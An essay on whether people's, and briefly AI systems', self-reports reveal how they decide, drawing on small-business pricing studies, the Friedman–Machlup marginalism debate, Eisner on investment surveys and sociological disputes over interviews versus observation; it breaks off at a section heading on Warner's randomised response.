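# Do People and AI Systems Know and Tell How They Decide? Self-Reports as Evidence

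## What a self-report claims and where it can go wrong

A self-report is what a person or an AI system says about how it decided. Psychologists, economists and AI researchers collect self-reports to learn about a decision procedure, meaning the steps or rule that actually turn a decision-maker's information into a choice. Asking is easy, and sometimes no other evidence is available. But people can explain a choice fluently with little idea of how they made it. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s over how often that happens, and a similar argument has now started about AI systems, which produce explanations of their answers on request.

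Suppose an interviewer asks a woman who runs a gift shop how she sets her prices, and she answers that she doubles what she pays the wholesaler. Many shops use this rule. OpenStax's *Retailing Strategy Decisions*, a textbook chapter, calls it keystone pricing and describes it as the easiest way to choose a markup. But comparing her price tags with her invoices would show that only some of her stock is priced this way.

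She is fictional, but her stock matches that of Gift Shop A, one of 88 small firms that the economist W. Warren Haynes (1962) studied through repeated interviews in *Pricing Decisions in Small Business*. The owner of Gift Shop A followed suggested prices on some items. She added 50 percent to the wholesale cost of goods she classed as competitive and 100 percent to the rest. Now and then she "gave a price" on something that had sat on the shelf too long. "I double it" fairly describes how she priced one group of goods, but not her pricing as a whole.

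Haynes thought this sort of gap was common. Many of the owners talked as though they priced on cost, but closer questioning brought out something more complicated. He studied whichever firms would cooperate, so his book gives no usable percentages. The economist Milton Friedman had already objected to such interviews, arguing that economic theories should be tested by their predictions, not by businessmen's answers. Even if he was right, anyone who wants to know how owners set prices has to work out what an answer like the shopkeeper's can be evidence of.

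### From the decision to the report

First, the shopkeeper carries out the procedure. She unpacks a vase, reads the invoice, thinks of a similar vase that sold within a week, and writes $40 on a tag. She may never have been aware of some of what went on in her mind in those few seconds. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), the paper behind much of the later dispute, borrows an example from the psychologist George Miller in which people are aware of an answer but not of the process that retrieved it. When asked for their mother's maiden name, they recall it at once, but when asked how they came up with it, they can say only that it just came.

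Of the things she could have noticed, she notices some. The psychologists Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, mark five places where awareness might be missing, and all of them have a counterpart in the shop:

- She may not register an event that affects her, such as customers picking up a vase and putting it back.
- She may see that a customer is a tourist without knowing that tourists pay more.
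- She may miss a cue altogether, like a diner who never registers that a dish's place on the menu influenced the order.
- She may know her cues and be wrong about how she combines them.
- She may not realise that she made a choice, for instance when she leaves last year's tags on.

These are possibilities. Newell and Shanks themselves think that convincing evidence of unconscious influence on decisions is scarce.

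The shopkeeper notices some of her own thinking by introspection, a way of learning about one's own mental processes that outside observers lack. Philosophers use the term narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), the process must at a minimum be about the mind, about one's own mind only, and about what is happening now or has only just finished. By that standard, the shopkeeper can introspect while she prices the vase, but when the interviewer comes a month later, she is at best remembering what she noticed at the time.

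The shopkeeper may be working out her pricing rule by looking along her own shelves, as anybody could. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, compare hearing a song in your head with inferring that there must be one because you have been humming. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, which is why researchers are interested in privileged access, the advantage a decider has over an equally informed observer in describing the decider's own process. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it more loosely, as being in a better position than anyone else to know one's own mental states, but requiring the observer to be equally informed makes the idea testable. Suppose the shopkeeper's assistant has seen every invoice and every tag. If the assistant describes the pricing just as well as the shopkeeper does,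 her answer gives no sign of inside knowledge, even if it is entirely correct. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, apply the same requirement to language models, whose self-reports must depend on something in the model's internal states that the input alone would not reveal.

Forgetting further reduces what she can report. She has priced hundreds of things since the vase, and she may remember the doubling but not the one that sold within a week. Newell and Shanks therefore want researchers to ask during the task, or as soon as possible afterwards if asking would disturb it.

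The person reporting must then put how she decided into words. The manager of a clothing store told Haynes that he might raise the markup on an item if it looked likely to sell. That is probably true, but it leaves out nearly everything another shopkeeper would need to do the same, such as how to tell by looking at a shirt whether it will sell.

The shopkeeper also chooses what to say. In a model of how people answer survey questions, a research-methods textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong makes editing the last step, after people have formed a judgment. One menswear dealer told Haynes that he had no ethical feelings about "charging what the traffic will bear", while the managers of two other menswear stores disapproved of competitors who varied their prices. A shopkeeper who socializes with those two managers has a motive for talking about her costs. Much editing is innocent, though.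 *Survey Questionnaire Construction* (2006), by Elizabeth Martin of the US Census Bureau, treats the interview as a conversation in which people answer the question they think the interviewer meant and leave out what they assume the interviewer knows. A shopkeeper is therefore unlikely to tell an economist that shops pay rent.

Finally, the listener has to interpret the report. Haynes gives "We price according to what our competitors are charging" as a typical reply to a mailed questionnaire. The firm might match its competitors, undercut them by a dollar, or stay 10% above them because its shop is nicer. It might do any of these on half its goods and ignore competitors on the other half. A researcher who writes down "matches competitors" has added something the owner didn't say.

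Survey researchers use a similar but shorter sequence, in which the respondent interprets the question, retrieves information, integrates it and responds. Martin cautions that little research shows people going through these steps in order. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, still finds the sequence useful but wants to add motives and social pressures, which it neglects. It seems safest to treat any such sequence as a list of places to look for an error.

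### Four things a report may be about

A shopkeeper's answer to "How do you set your prices?" can contain four separate claims. Suppose she bought a vase for $20 and sells it for $40, while a rival across the road sells the same vase for $41.

| What the claim is about | What she says | What she does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The choice | The vase is $40 | The tag reads $40 |
| The factors considered | What I paid, and what the shop across the road charges | She looks at both |
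| The weight of each factor | Cost counts for most | If the rival stocks an item, its cost to her makes no difference |
| The rule that combines them | I double the cost | She goes a dollar under the rival, and doubles the cost only when the rival does not stock the item |

She is right about the choice and the factors but wrong about the weights and the rule. Nobody could detect the error from the vase, because doubling $20 and taking a dollar off $41 both give $40. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general point that people can correctly list the reasons they considered and still be wrong about why those reasons led them to their conclusion. An interviewer who checks the factors and finds them correct can easily make the mistake of trusting the rest of the answer.

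Morris and colleagues had people choose between homes that varied in attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then asked how much weight each attribute had carried and what rule had turned those weights into a choice. The textbook rule multiplies each attribute by its weight and adds up the results, while a common shortcut uses only one attribute. Weights and rules need separate questions because someone can report the weights well and the rule badly. The answers still have to be read together, since a weight means something only within a rule. In the gift shop, cost alone determines her prices for goods that the rival does not carry and has no effect on her prices for the rest, so an average weight of, say, one half would describe none of her prices.

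A self-report can name a plausible factor but give an implausible rule for using it. Haynes describes a printing firm whose manager claimed to price on full cost, including overheads, whether business was good or bad. He even insisted that he would count the higher fixed cost per job when work was short. Followed literally, that rule would make him raise prices in a slump. Haynes thought the manager probably avoided this by varying the markup, and suspected that costs mattered less in such firms' pricing than the firms believed.

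### Reasons and causes

Asked why the vase is $40, the shopkeeper might say that a shop has rent to pay and that doubling the cost leaves enough to pay it. That answer is a justification because it counts in favour of the price, whether or not she had thought of it before the interview. A cause is something that produced the price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives an example in which the justification is not the cause. Reducing child obesity may be a good reason to tax sugary drinks, but a government may tax them because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar ones. If the government brings in the tax to reduce obesity, the justification is also the cause.

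Whatever the person took to be a good reason at the time falls in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She has not been, so nothing justifies the killing, but her supposed infidelity is still his reason for it.

The philosopher Constantine Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, builds a defence of ordinary self-reports on this. He imagines a Professor Moody, who believes that he grades essays purely on merit but whose moods affect what he sees in them. A reference to Julio Iglesias strikes him as pedestrian one day but might have struck him as imaginative on another. If asked about a low mark, Moody will mention the pedestrian reference, and Sandis holds that this correctly states his reason. The mood explains something different, namely why the reference looked like a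 reason to him. On this view, showing that people are unaware of such influences does not show that they are wrong about their reasons, and a psychologist who simply asks "why?" leaves them to guess whether the question is about their reasons or about those influences.

The distinction seems right, which would mean that Moody isn't making things up. It is less useful to a student who wants to predict next week's mark. The same essay gets a different grade when Moody's mood changes, so a description of how he decides is incomplete if it omits his mood, even if it records his reasons faithfully.

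People can correctly report their immediate reason for a decision even if they have forgotten where that reason came from. In an example from Newell and Shanks, a diner orders spinach because she believes it is healthy, a belief she holds because her mother once told her it was a good source of iron. She may have forgotten her mother's advice and still be able to say why she ordered the spinach. Similarly, Gift Shop A's markups came from custom, imitation and wholesalers' advice, but forgetting which wholesaler had advised her would not make an owner wrong about how she prices now.

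We can test whether a factor caused a choice by asking whether the choice would have changed if only that factor had been different. If the vase had cost the shopkeeper $22, her stated rule would have given a price of $44, but she would still have charged $40. If the rival had charged $51, she would have charged $50, though her stated rule would still have given $40. So the rival's price was a cause of her price, and the invoice, within that range, was not.

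The test can miss a real cause. Suppose the wholesaler also suggests $40, and she would have used that figure if the rival had not stocked the vase. Without the rival, her price would be the same, even though she did base it on the rival's. The test detects the rival's influence only if the wholesaler's suggestion is removed as well. The test also counts too much as a cause, since without a kiln there would have been no vase to price. So the question has to name a definite alternative, such as a rival at $51. Even a cause that passes the test may not be a reason, as Moody's mood shows. Nobody can price the same vase again under changed conditions, so researchers usually have to vary one factor across many similar choices and see whether the choices change with it.

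### Unwilling, unaware or lost for words

If a shopkeeper knows that she bases her prices on her rival's, but talks about her costs to hide it, she is dissembling, which means knowingly giving a false or incomplete account of how she decided. Her explanation will often be a socially approved account, one she gives because her group accepts it as a proper reason.

If a seller does not know that her rival's prices influence hers, and sincerely explains a price by her costs, she is confabulating. Confabulation is a sincere explanation made up without access to the real cause. In Nisbett and Wilson's study, the position of a pair of stockings on a table influenced shoppers' choices, but the shoppers did not mention this when explaining what they chose. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain such choices with a theory about what would plausibly cause them. That theory may happen to be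 right, so a correct answer does not prove that the speaker had access to the real cause.

Or the clothing manager may price very well but be unable to explain how. Her eye for what will sell looks like a tacit skill, an ability that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. An interviewer may hear her brief answer and wrongly conclude that her procedure is simple.

It can be hard to tell whether a single answer is wrong, and in what way. The owner of a silver shop told Haynes he did not know why he kept his repair prices down, although he had almost no competition for repairs. He said he was not afraid of losing business, but he also had a "feeling" that volume might fall if he charged more, and he brought up income tax. He may have been hiding something, or he may have had a sense of his customers that he could not put into words. Haynes concluded that the owner had apparently never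 thought the matter through. If so, "I don't know" was an accurate report.

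## The economists' case against asking businessmen

Other economists had asked business owners how they chose their prices before Haynes did. Hubert Henderson founded the Oxford Economists' Research Group in the 1930s. From 1936 to 1939, a group of Oxford tutors interviewed entrepreneurs about prices and investment, according to *Roy Harrod and the Oxford Economists' Research Group's Inquiry on Prices* (Besomi, 1998). The answers surprised them. According to Lee's *The history of the Oxford challenge to marginalism, 1934-1952*, businessmen disregarded the pricing method that economic theory attributed to them. R. L. Hall and C. J. Hitch published the results on pricing in *Price Theory and Business Behaviour* in 1939. They concluded from the answers of 38 businessmen that firms set prices at "full cost" and do not try to equate marginal cost with marginal revenue.

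### Two rules for setting a price

Full cost means everything a unit costs, including its share of the overheads. Suppose a firm makes lamps. Materials and labour come to $8 a lamp, rent and other overheads come to $100 a day, and the firm expects to make 100 lamps a day, so the overheads add $1 to each. The firm adds another $1 for profit and charges $10, without asking how many lamps it would sell at some other price. Heflebower (1955), in *Full Costs, Cost Changes, and Prices*, points out that the output used in this calculation is an assumption. In one survey, British firms typically regarded 80 to 85 percent of capacity as normal.

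The marginal rule begins with that question. Marginal cost is what one more lamp would add to the firm's costs, here $8, since the rent stays the same. Marginal revenue is what one more lamp would add to its revenue, which is less than the price. Say the firm sells 100 lamps a day at $10 and would have to cut the price to $9.98 to sell 101. It would take in $9.98 for the extra lamp but lose two cents on each of the other 100, so its marginal revenue is $7.98. That nearly equals the marginal cost, so the firm has nothing to gain by cutting its price. If marginal revenue were well above $8, the firm should lower its price to sell more lamps, and if marginal revenue were well below $8, the firm should raise its price and sell fewer.

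Both rules give $10 here only because of the numbers in the example. If the landlord raises the rent by $50 a day, the full-cost firm adds 50 cents to the price of every lamp. A firm following the marginal rule leaves the price alone, because one more lamp still costs $8 to make. If customers become less sensitive to price, the firm following the marginal rule raises its price, while the full-cost firm keeps the same one. Businessmen seem to have found the marginal rule strange as well as unfamiliar. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1939 that most of them thought it would soon bankrupt anyone who practised it.

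The Oxford answers were more mixed than the conclusion drawn from them, though. Heflebower quotes Hall and Hitch as saying that a few of the businessmen admitted they might charge more than full cost when demand was exceptionally high, and that a greater number might charge less when it was exceptionally depressed. He also argues that demand enters the formula through the profit margin, which firms adjust by experience to what their rivals do. General Motors calculated an elaborate full-cost price for its cars but generally quoted a lower one. "We price at full cost" may therefore be like the gift-shop owner's "I double it", which describes the start of the calculation fairly well but is a poor guide to the final price.

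### Lester, Machlup and the overtaking driver

In 1946 the American economist Richard Lester made a similar attack on the theory of employment. In that theory, a firm hires workers until one more would add no more to its revenue than to its wage bill, so it employs fewer people when wages rise. Lester used surveys of businessmen to argue that employers do not decide this way. He also thought it would be utterly impractical for the manager of a plant with many processes to work out marginal costs and revenues for each one.

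Fritz Machlup replied in the same year by comparing the firm to a driver who wants to overtake a truck. He restated the comparison two decades later in *Theories of the Firm* (Machlup, 1967), a lecture to the American Economic Association. In that version, a theoretical driver has to estimate the speeds of three vehicles and the distances between them, allow for how fast his own car can accelerate, and calculate whether he has room. An actual driver "sizes up" the situation and goes ahead. Nobody would reject the theory just because drivers cannot report the calculation. Machlup thought that Lester and his allies were making this mistake when they took the difficulty of calculating marginal cost to refute marginal analysis.

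The comparison answers the complaint that managers can't do the sums, but it gives no reason to believe managers are as good at setting prices as drivers are at overtaking. A driver who misjudges the gap finds out within seconds, while a manager who charges $10 when $12 would have earned more may never find out.

Lester also had evidence about what firms did. He argued that the theory did not fit the employment effects of the Papen plan, a German government scheme, or those of changes in American minimum wages. Among those who replied in that exchange, only George Stigler, in a brief comment, discussed this evidence. Machlup later judged the dispute a draw. Textbooks went on teaching marginal analysis, and researchers went on looking for something better. Machlup and Lester came to work in the same department and remained "the best of friends".

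### Friedman's argument

Milton Friedman thought both sides had spent too long on how businessmen reach their decisions. A later book with the same title as his 1953 essay, *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, calls the essay the "most cited, influential, and controversial" writing on method in twentieth-century economics. *The Philosophy of Economics* (Hausman 2007) reprints it with two of the replies.

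Friedman argues that the purpose of a theory is to predict things nobody has yet observed, and that it should be judged by how well it predicts the kind of thing it was designed to explain. Price theory is meant to explain market prices and quantities, not how managers think. A manager's account of his thinking therefore cannot count against the theory if it predicts prices correctly.

Friedman argues that only a theory's predictions can show whether its assumptions are close enough to true. The standard formula for falling bodies assumes a vacuum, where air pressure is zero, but the pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch. That is close enough to zero for a heavy ball dropped from a roof, but not for a feather. We know this from comparing the formula's predictions with how each object falls, and we could not have learned it from the pressure alone.

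Friedman then turns to an expert billiard player. We could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he knows the mathematics of the table, estimates every angle exactly and instantly calculates the best path. This is an as-if model, which predicts behaviour without claiming that the decider carries out its calculations. Asked how he does it, the player says that he "just figures it out" and rubs a rabbit's foot to make sure. Friedman considers this answer about as helpful as a businessman's statement that he prices at average cost, with minor deviations when the market requires them.

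We trust the billiard model because somebody who regularly missed would not be an expert. For firms, Friedman replaces practice with natural selection. A firm may set its prices by habit or even by chance. If it happens to act roughly as a profit-maximizer would, it prospers and expands. Otherwise it loses money and eventually closes unless someone subsidizes it. The surviving firms will then behave as if they had calculated, however they actually set their prices.

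This is the background to his best-known gibe, which compares testing economic theories by questioning businessmen with testing theories of longevity by asking octogenarians why they have lived so long. An 80-year-old may credit a nightly glass of whisky. She knows she drank it, but she cannot know whether she would have died sooner without it. Similarly, a shop owner may not know why his shop survived when others closed.

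The comparison suits that question but is much weaker for the one Hall and Hitch asked. Nobody lives to 80 by carrying out a procedure, so the octogenarian could not have noticed herself following one. The lamp maker did work out a price, so he had a chance to notice how he did it, though he may misdescribe it.

In his note 22, Friedman lists Hall and Hitch among the studies he objects to, but he allows that asking people about their motives and beliefs may be "extremely valuable" for suggesting why a prediction failed, and so for building new hypotheses or revising old ones. He still calls such questions "almost entirely useless" for testing hypotheses.

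### When the procedure makes a difference

The lamp maker can be used to check how far the as-if argument goes. Economists measure customers' sensitivity to price by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity *e* is the same at every price, marginal revenue at a price *p* is *p*(1 − 1/*e*). Setting this equal to a constant unit cost *c* gives the most profitable price:

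*p* = *c* × *e* / (*e* − 1)

With a unit cost of $8 and an elasticity of 5, the best price is $8 × 5/4, or $10. An owner who has never heard of elasticity and adds 25 percent to his unit cost also charges $10.

| Conditions | Most profitable price | Cost plus 25 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit cost $8, elasticity 5 | $10 | $10 |
| Unit cost $12, elasticity 5 | $15 | $15 |
| Unit cost $8, elasticity 3 | $12 | $10 |

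An economist could watch this firm through years of changing costs without telling the two procedures apart, because the as-if model would predict every price correctly. Then a competitor closes, customers have fewer alternatives, and the elasticity falls to 3. The model now predicts that the price will rise by a fifth, to $12, but the owner's rule keeps it at $10. If he had told an interviewer "I add 25 percent", his answer would have given the better prediction.

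Market selection may not correct the lamp maker's price soon. Suppose he still sells 100 lamps a day at $10, making $200 after materials and labour. At $12 he would sell about 58 lamps and make about $231. He loses the extra $31 a day but still makes money, and his accounts don't show the sales he would have made at a price he never tried. The rival most likely to punish a mistake has just gone out of business. Friedman's argument from survival is therefore weakest where there is little competition, and Machlup notes that proponents of the best-known alternatives to marginal analysis mainly hope to replace it in industries with few firms.

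A defender of Friedman could reply that the 25 percent must have come from somewhere, and that the owner will change it if it stops working. Gift Shop A partly supports this. If the invoice price was its owner's marginal cost, the formula gives her 50 percent markup on competitive goods for an elasticity of 3, and her 100 percent markup on the rest for an elasticity of 2. Nobody measured the elasticities in her shop, but she did set a lower markup on goods that customers could more easily buy elsewhere. Williams (1970) found no entrepreneurs who explicitly used marginal analysis, but found some indication that many had developed a cruder version of it, which worked reasonably well although they often reacted slowly. The as-if model may therefore predict a firm's prices better over several years, and the owner's stated rule may predict them better over the next few months. An interviewer who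 hears "I add 25 percent" should ask when the figure last changed, and why.

Friedman gives an example of an as-if model that works for one question and fails for another. He expected that treating American cigarette companies as perfect competitors would correctly predict how a tax would affect retail prices. The same model failed to predict the effect of price controls in the Second World War. Costs presumably rose while the law held prices down, so perfect competitors would have made fewer cigarettes, but the companies made substantially more. He suggests that each was trying to protect its brand and its share of the market. Executives might well have told an interviewer this beforehand, though Friedman thought economists would have seen the problem with the model without asking.

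In a reply to Friedman, Hausman compares a theory with a used car. Even if the buyer cares only about how the car will run, it's useful to have a mechanic look under the hood, because a test drive covers just a few miles and the mechanic can learn something about how the car will run after that. The inspection matters most when the car has broken down or the buyer wants to use it in new conditions. The change in elasticity from 5 to 3 was a new condition of this kind.

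Herbert Simon, whose 1963 reply appears in the same collection, doubted that anyone had tested Friedman's claim that firms end up at the prices and quantities that maximize profit. To check it directly, an economist would have to know what those prices and quantities were, and Simon thought economists were no better placed to find out than the firms. The argument from survival has the same defect, since nobody can identify the firms that maximize profit and see whether they are the ones that survive. But there was plenty of evidence about whether businessmen can and do make the necessary calculations, and most of it suggested that they don't. Simon wanted economists to find out what firms actually do and build a theory of markets on that.

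His objection seems right about price levels but weaker about price changes. An economist who cannot tell whether $10 is the best price for a lamp can still check whether a tax raised the price. But a successful prediction may support several theories at once, as the first two rows of the table show. Melitz (1965), in *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions*, argues that a correct prediction confirms a hypothesis less when the hypothesis was derived from false assumptions. On this view, a credible report that the owner just adds 25 percent should make us less confident in the model's next prediction, though its past successes still count.

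### True answers and misleading totals

Robert Eisner had a different worry about interviews, which would remain even if every businessman described his own decisions perfectly. He had interviewed executives of large manufacturing companies in 1951 and 1952. In *Interview and Other Survey Techniques and the Study of Investment* (Eisner, 1957), he asks the reader to imagine an investigator who interviews applicants to find out how many people get into medical school. Successful applicants credit their good grades and letters, rejected applicants blame poor grades or discrimination, and all of them are right. Their answers explain why one applicant got a place and another did not. But the investigator learns almost nothing from them about the number of places, which depends in the short run on the schools' facilities and in the long run on the demand for doctors.

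Eisner thought economists had made this mistake about interest rates. The Oxford group had also asked about investment, first in meetings with 37 businessmen and then in a questionnaire that P. W. S. Andrews sent to 1,308 firms in February 1939. Only 313 replied. Andrews asked managing directors whether interest rates or the availability of money had ever affected their spending on plant, repairs or stocks. Many investigators who asked businessmen such questions concluded from the answers that the interest rate hardly matters.

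To show why this does not follow, Eisner imagines an economy in which only sales and interest rates affect investment. Each firm's sales rise or fall by about 10 percent a year, but the gains and losses offset each other, so total sales stay the same. The interest rate also changes for every firm, say from 5 percent to 4.5. In an example with invented figures, there are 100 firms. Fifty gain sales and each invest $20,000 more as a result, while the other fifty lose sales and each invest $20,000 less. The lower interest rate leads every firm to invest $1,000 more. If asked what drove its investment, every firm can truthfully answer that sales mattered 20 times as much as interest. But the effects of sales cancel out across firms, so the whole $100,000 rise in total investment comes from the lower interest rate.

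Counting answers can also mislead because most investment projects are clearly worth doing or clearly not, so a small change in interest costs will change the decision on only the few in between. Eisner thought that interest rates could play their traditional role even if only 5 percent of firms paid any attention to them. If he was right, a survey in which 95 percent of firms accurately called interest irrelevant would not refute the theory.

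Eisner objected to the way others had concluded that interest rates matter little, but he did not claim that they matter much. He thought that changes in total sales were a major cause of changes in total investment. He also thought interviews could improve a theory. If executives say that they ignore the interest rate but worry about their ratio of debt to equity, an economist has another variable to test, which may itself depend on interest rates.

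### Which questions the objection covers

Machlup used his drivers to separate questions that the as-if theory can answer from those it cannot. He lists four:

- How fast will traffic move?
- How fast will Mr. X drive?
- How will fog affect the speed of traffic?
- How will fog affect Mr. X's speed?

The theory of overtaking answers only the third question, and it predicts only that traffic will slow down, not by how much. It gives only a presumption about what Mr. X will do in the fog, and his own habits may overturn it. Even the prediction about traffic needs a large number of cars, because three drivers on a nearly empty road may all be confident.

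Friedman's case holds up well for questions like the third. A tax on lamps may raise their price much as marginal analysis predicts even if no lamp maker has ever calculated a marginal cost, and 38 interviews showing that none of them does are not enough to refute the prediction. He could also fairly ask his critics for a theory that predicts better. But he went too far in calling businessmen's answers almost useless as tests. If two pricing procedures have produced the same prices so far but would produce different ones next year, an owner's report of which one he uses is evidence about next year's prices. It may be poor evidence, since the owner may be hiding something or be wrong, but economists have to establish that by checking reports against behaviour. Economists such as Alan Blinder and Truman Bewley later went back to interviewing firms.

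The as-if model does not explain how Mr. X decides when to overtake or how the lamp maker arrives at $10, because it leaves the decision procedure open by design. Its successes therefore cannot show that the lamp maker's account is false. Similarly, a perfect forecast of the billiard player's shots would not show whether he "just figures it out" or has a method he could describe if pressed.

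## Approved accounts and deliberate concealment

Suppose a lamp maker raises his price from $10 to $12 because his only competitor has closed. When an economist asks why, the lamp maker says that materials have become more expensive. People give answers like this for at least four reasons, and a method that works against one may be useless against another.

He may fear a penalty. If the competitor is still in business and the two of them agreed to charge $12, a true answer would be a confession to price-fixing. He might tell the truth if he were sure nobody could trace the answer to him.

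The company's press officer may say the same thing about materials without lying. Her job is to repeat the reason the company gave her, much as a magistrate deciding on bail has to give reasons that the law accepts. Promising her anonymity would achieve little, because she may know nothing more. It would be better to question the people who made the decision, or to read what they wrote at the time. According to Eisner, Michael Gort interviewed executives of 25 electric utilities in 1950 and also examined internal documents at 14 of them, partly because people tend to rationalize their past decisions.

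The lamp maker may instead be trying to please the economist. Eisner wondered whether executives reported so many formulas and calculations mainly to satisfy economists' desire for method. He thought their first impulse, to treat each decision as a special case, might have been accurate. Survey researchers call the tendency to give answers that make a good impression social desirability bias. *Do RRT and the Crosswise Model Produce Valid Measurements of Sensitive Items* (Hoeglinger, Diekmann and Jann, 2014) lists it alongside fear of consequences as a reason people hide things like tax evasion. Using a different interviewer or a computer may help.

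Finally, the lamp maker may have blamed materials so often that he now believes it. If so, he is no longer hiding anything, and neither anonymity nor a new interviewer will change his answer. Something similar seems to happen when people report their habits. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Survey Self-Reports* points out that people give flattering answers even in mail and web surveys, where there is no interviewer to impress. In the study, people answered a web survey about exercise, then texted updates on their main activities for five days. The paper attributes the exaggeration to identity, meaning that people who think of themselves as active answer as an active person would.

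### Where acceptable reasons come from

The lamp maker's excuse about materials was ready-made. The American sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in 1940 that groups supply the reasons their members may give. He treated motives as the words people use to explain their own or others' conduct, rather than as inner drives, and thought that each social setting had its own stock of them, a "vocabulary of motive". According to the reference entry *vocabularies of motive*, the phrase comes from the literary critic Kenneth Burke. The lamp maker could tell his investors that customers had nowhere else to go, and they would probably congratulate him, but he would not say that to the customers.

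Scott and Lyman (1968), in *Accounts*, studied what people say when somebody questions their conduct. They define an account as a statement that explains unexpected or improper behaviour, and divide accounts into two types. With an excuse, the speaker plays down his responsibility: "My supplier put his prices up, so I had no choice." With a justification, he accepts responsibility but denies doing anything wrong: "The extra profit keeps twenty people in work." Poulson (2017) quotes their description of excuses as "socially approved vocabularies". An economist who asks "Why did you raise your price?" may only want information, but the lamp maker may hear a demand for an account and give one.

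When a group supplies the reasons, its members can give the same reason even if they decide in different ways. Jerolmack and Khan (2014), in *Talk Is Cheap*, cite the sociologist Charles Warriner's 1958 description of a small Kansas community. Its residents said publicly that drinking was wrong and voted to keep the town dry, though many of them drank moderately at home. A survey might have shown near-unanimous disapproval of drinking, which would have described the town's official morality quite accurately.

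In a subtler case, Annette Lareau found that middle-class and working-class American mothers expressed similar beliefs about devoted mothering in interviews. When she watched the families at home, the middle-class parents filled their children's time with organized activities and negotiated with them, while the working-class parents gave their children more free time but set firm rules.

The approved reason can be one that people outside the group would not respect. In a study published in 1967, Elliot Liebow reported that poor black men explained their broken marriages by calling themselves "dogs" who could not stay faithful. After watching them for a long time, he concluded that they had left to avoid facing their failure as breadwinners.

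This is a problem for the Oxford interviews. If British manufacturers in the 1930s regarded cost as the proper basis for a price, even one who charged whatever he could get might have said "full cost". Thirty-eight such answers would then be much weaker evidence than 38 independent observations of how firms set prices. A few manufacturers admitted charging more when demand was high. If that was less respectable to admit, it probably deserves more weight than another mention of cost.

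A shared account can still influence what people do. Mills thought people consider in advance whether they could defend an act, and may drop it if they could not. A shopkeeper who could not justify charging $60 for a vase to her neighbours may never charge it. Tavory (2020), in *Interviews and Inference*, adds that other people arrange their actions around what someone has said, which makes it harder for the speaker to do something else. So when owners agree that prices should follow costs, an interviewer may have learned which prices they would be embarrassed to charge, even if the owners choose among the remaining prices in different ways.

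### The dispute over "Talk Is Cheap"

Jerolmack and Khan thought that many sociologists had stopped worrying about the gap between words and deeds. They used the term "attitudinal fallacy" for inferring what people do in real situations from what they say. In their oldest example, from the 1930s, Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. Hotels, restaurants and campgrounds refused them service once in 251 visits. When he asked the same proprietors six months later whether they would accept a Chinese guest, only one said yes.

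In a more recent study by Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian, employers talked as though they discriminated less than they did. Judging by their answers to a survey describing a black male applicant with a criminal record, 61.7 percent would have responded favourably. When such men actually applied, 14.7 percent of employers called back. LaPiere's proprietors had talked as though they discriminated more than they did, so researchers cannot fix the problem by adjusting every answer in the same direction.

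Both comparisons are imperfect, but the mismatches seem unlikely to account for gaps this large. LaPiere asked about an unspecified Chinese guest, but the proprietors had met a particular couple travelling with him. Pager and Quillian compared employers' willingness to hire with their phone calls to applicants, and an employer may be willing to hire someone and still call another applicant first.

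Jerolmack and Khan do not think most of these people were lying. In a 1958 example they discuss, a housewife tells an interviewer that she believes in careful budgeting, then buys an expensive dress while shopping with a friend she feels competitive with. It makes little sense to ask which was her real attitude, because she was in a different situation each time. Jerolmack and Khan therefore want researchers who study action to watch it, preferably through ethnography, which means spending long periods among the people they study. They accept that people's answers predict some behaviour well, especially voting, and that interviews can help researchers study events nobody could observe.

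In his reply, *The "Attitudinal Fallacy" Is a Fallacy* (2014), Stephen Vaisey argued, as Tavory summarizes it, that words and deeds are fairly closely, if imperfectly, related. He relied on *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006), which combined results from 128 experimental conditions and 4,598 people. The average correlation between attitudes and later behaviour was 0.52, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was higher when the attitudes were stable and easy to recall. *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (Kraus, 1995), an earlier review of 88 studies, found an average of 0.38. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in behaviour associated with attitudes, about 27 percent and 14 percent respectively.

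These averages are compatible with what Pager and Quillian found. A correlation measures whether the people who express more willingness also act on it more. If every employer overstated his chance of calling back by the same amount, the correlation would be perfect, but every forecast based on the survey would be too high. Vaisey's evidence gives researchers some reason to trust comparisons between people, but much less reason to trust the percentages.

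Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, object that predicting behaviour is too narrow a test of interviews. They use interviews to learn how people classify others, what they imagine and what they consider a good life, much of which never shows in behaviour. They also point out that an observer can see what people do without knowing why. Two people may act differently in the same situation because one can count on family help and the other has a prison record, and the observer might have to ask to find out. Lamont and Swidler concede that interviews encourage people to tell a more coherent story than their lives warrant.

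Other critics defended interviewing on practical grounds. Cerulo (2014), in *Reassessing the Problem Response to Jerolmack and Khan*, and Paul DiMaggio argued that interviewers can work around the worst difficulties. Ethnographers have their own credibility problems. *Interrogating Ethnography* (2017) criticized common practices in the field and suggested how to make them more rigorous, a subject its author revisited in Social Science Space's *Parsing Fact and Perception in Ethnography* (2021).

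Jerolmack and Khan seem right that a statement about what someone would do cannot replace watching them do it, at least until someone has checked how well it predicts their behaviour. Their critics seem right that watching leaves a lot out. An ethnographer who spent a month in the gift shop would see the owner cross the road to look at her rival's window, something she might never mention. But he would struggle to tell whether she was setting a price or admiring the display, and the obvious way to find out is to ask her. Most of the evidence on both sides concerns attitudes and intentions, and a person can predict her own behaviour correctly but misdescribe how she chose it, or the reverse.

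### Warner's randomised question

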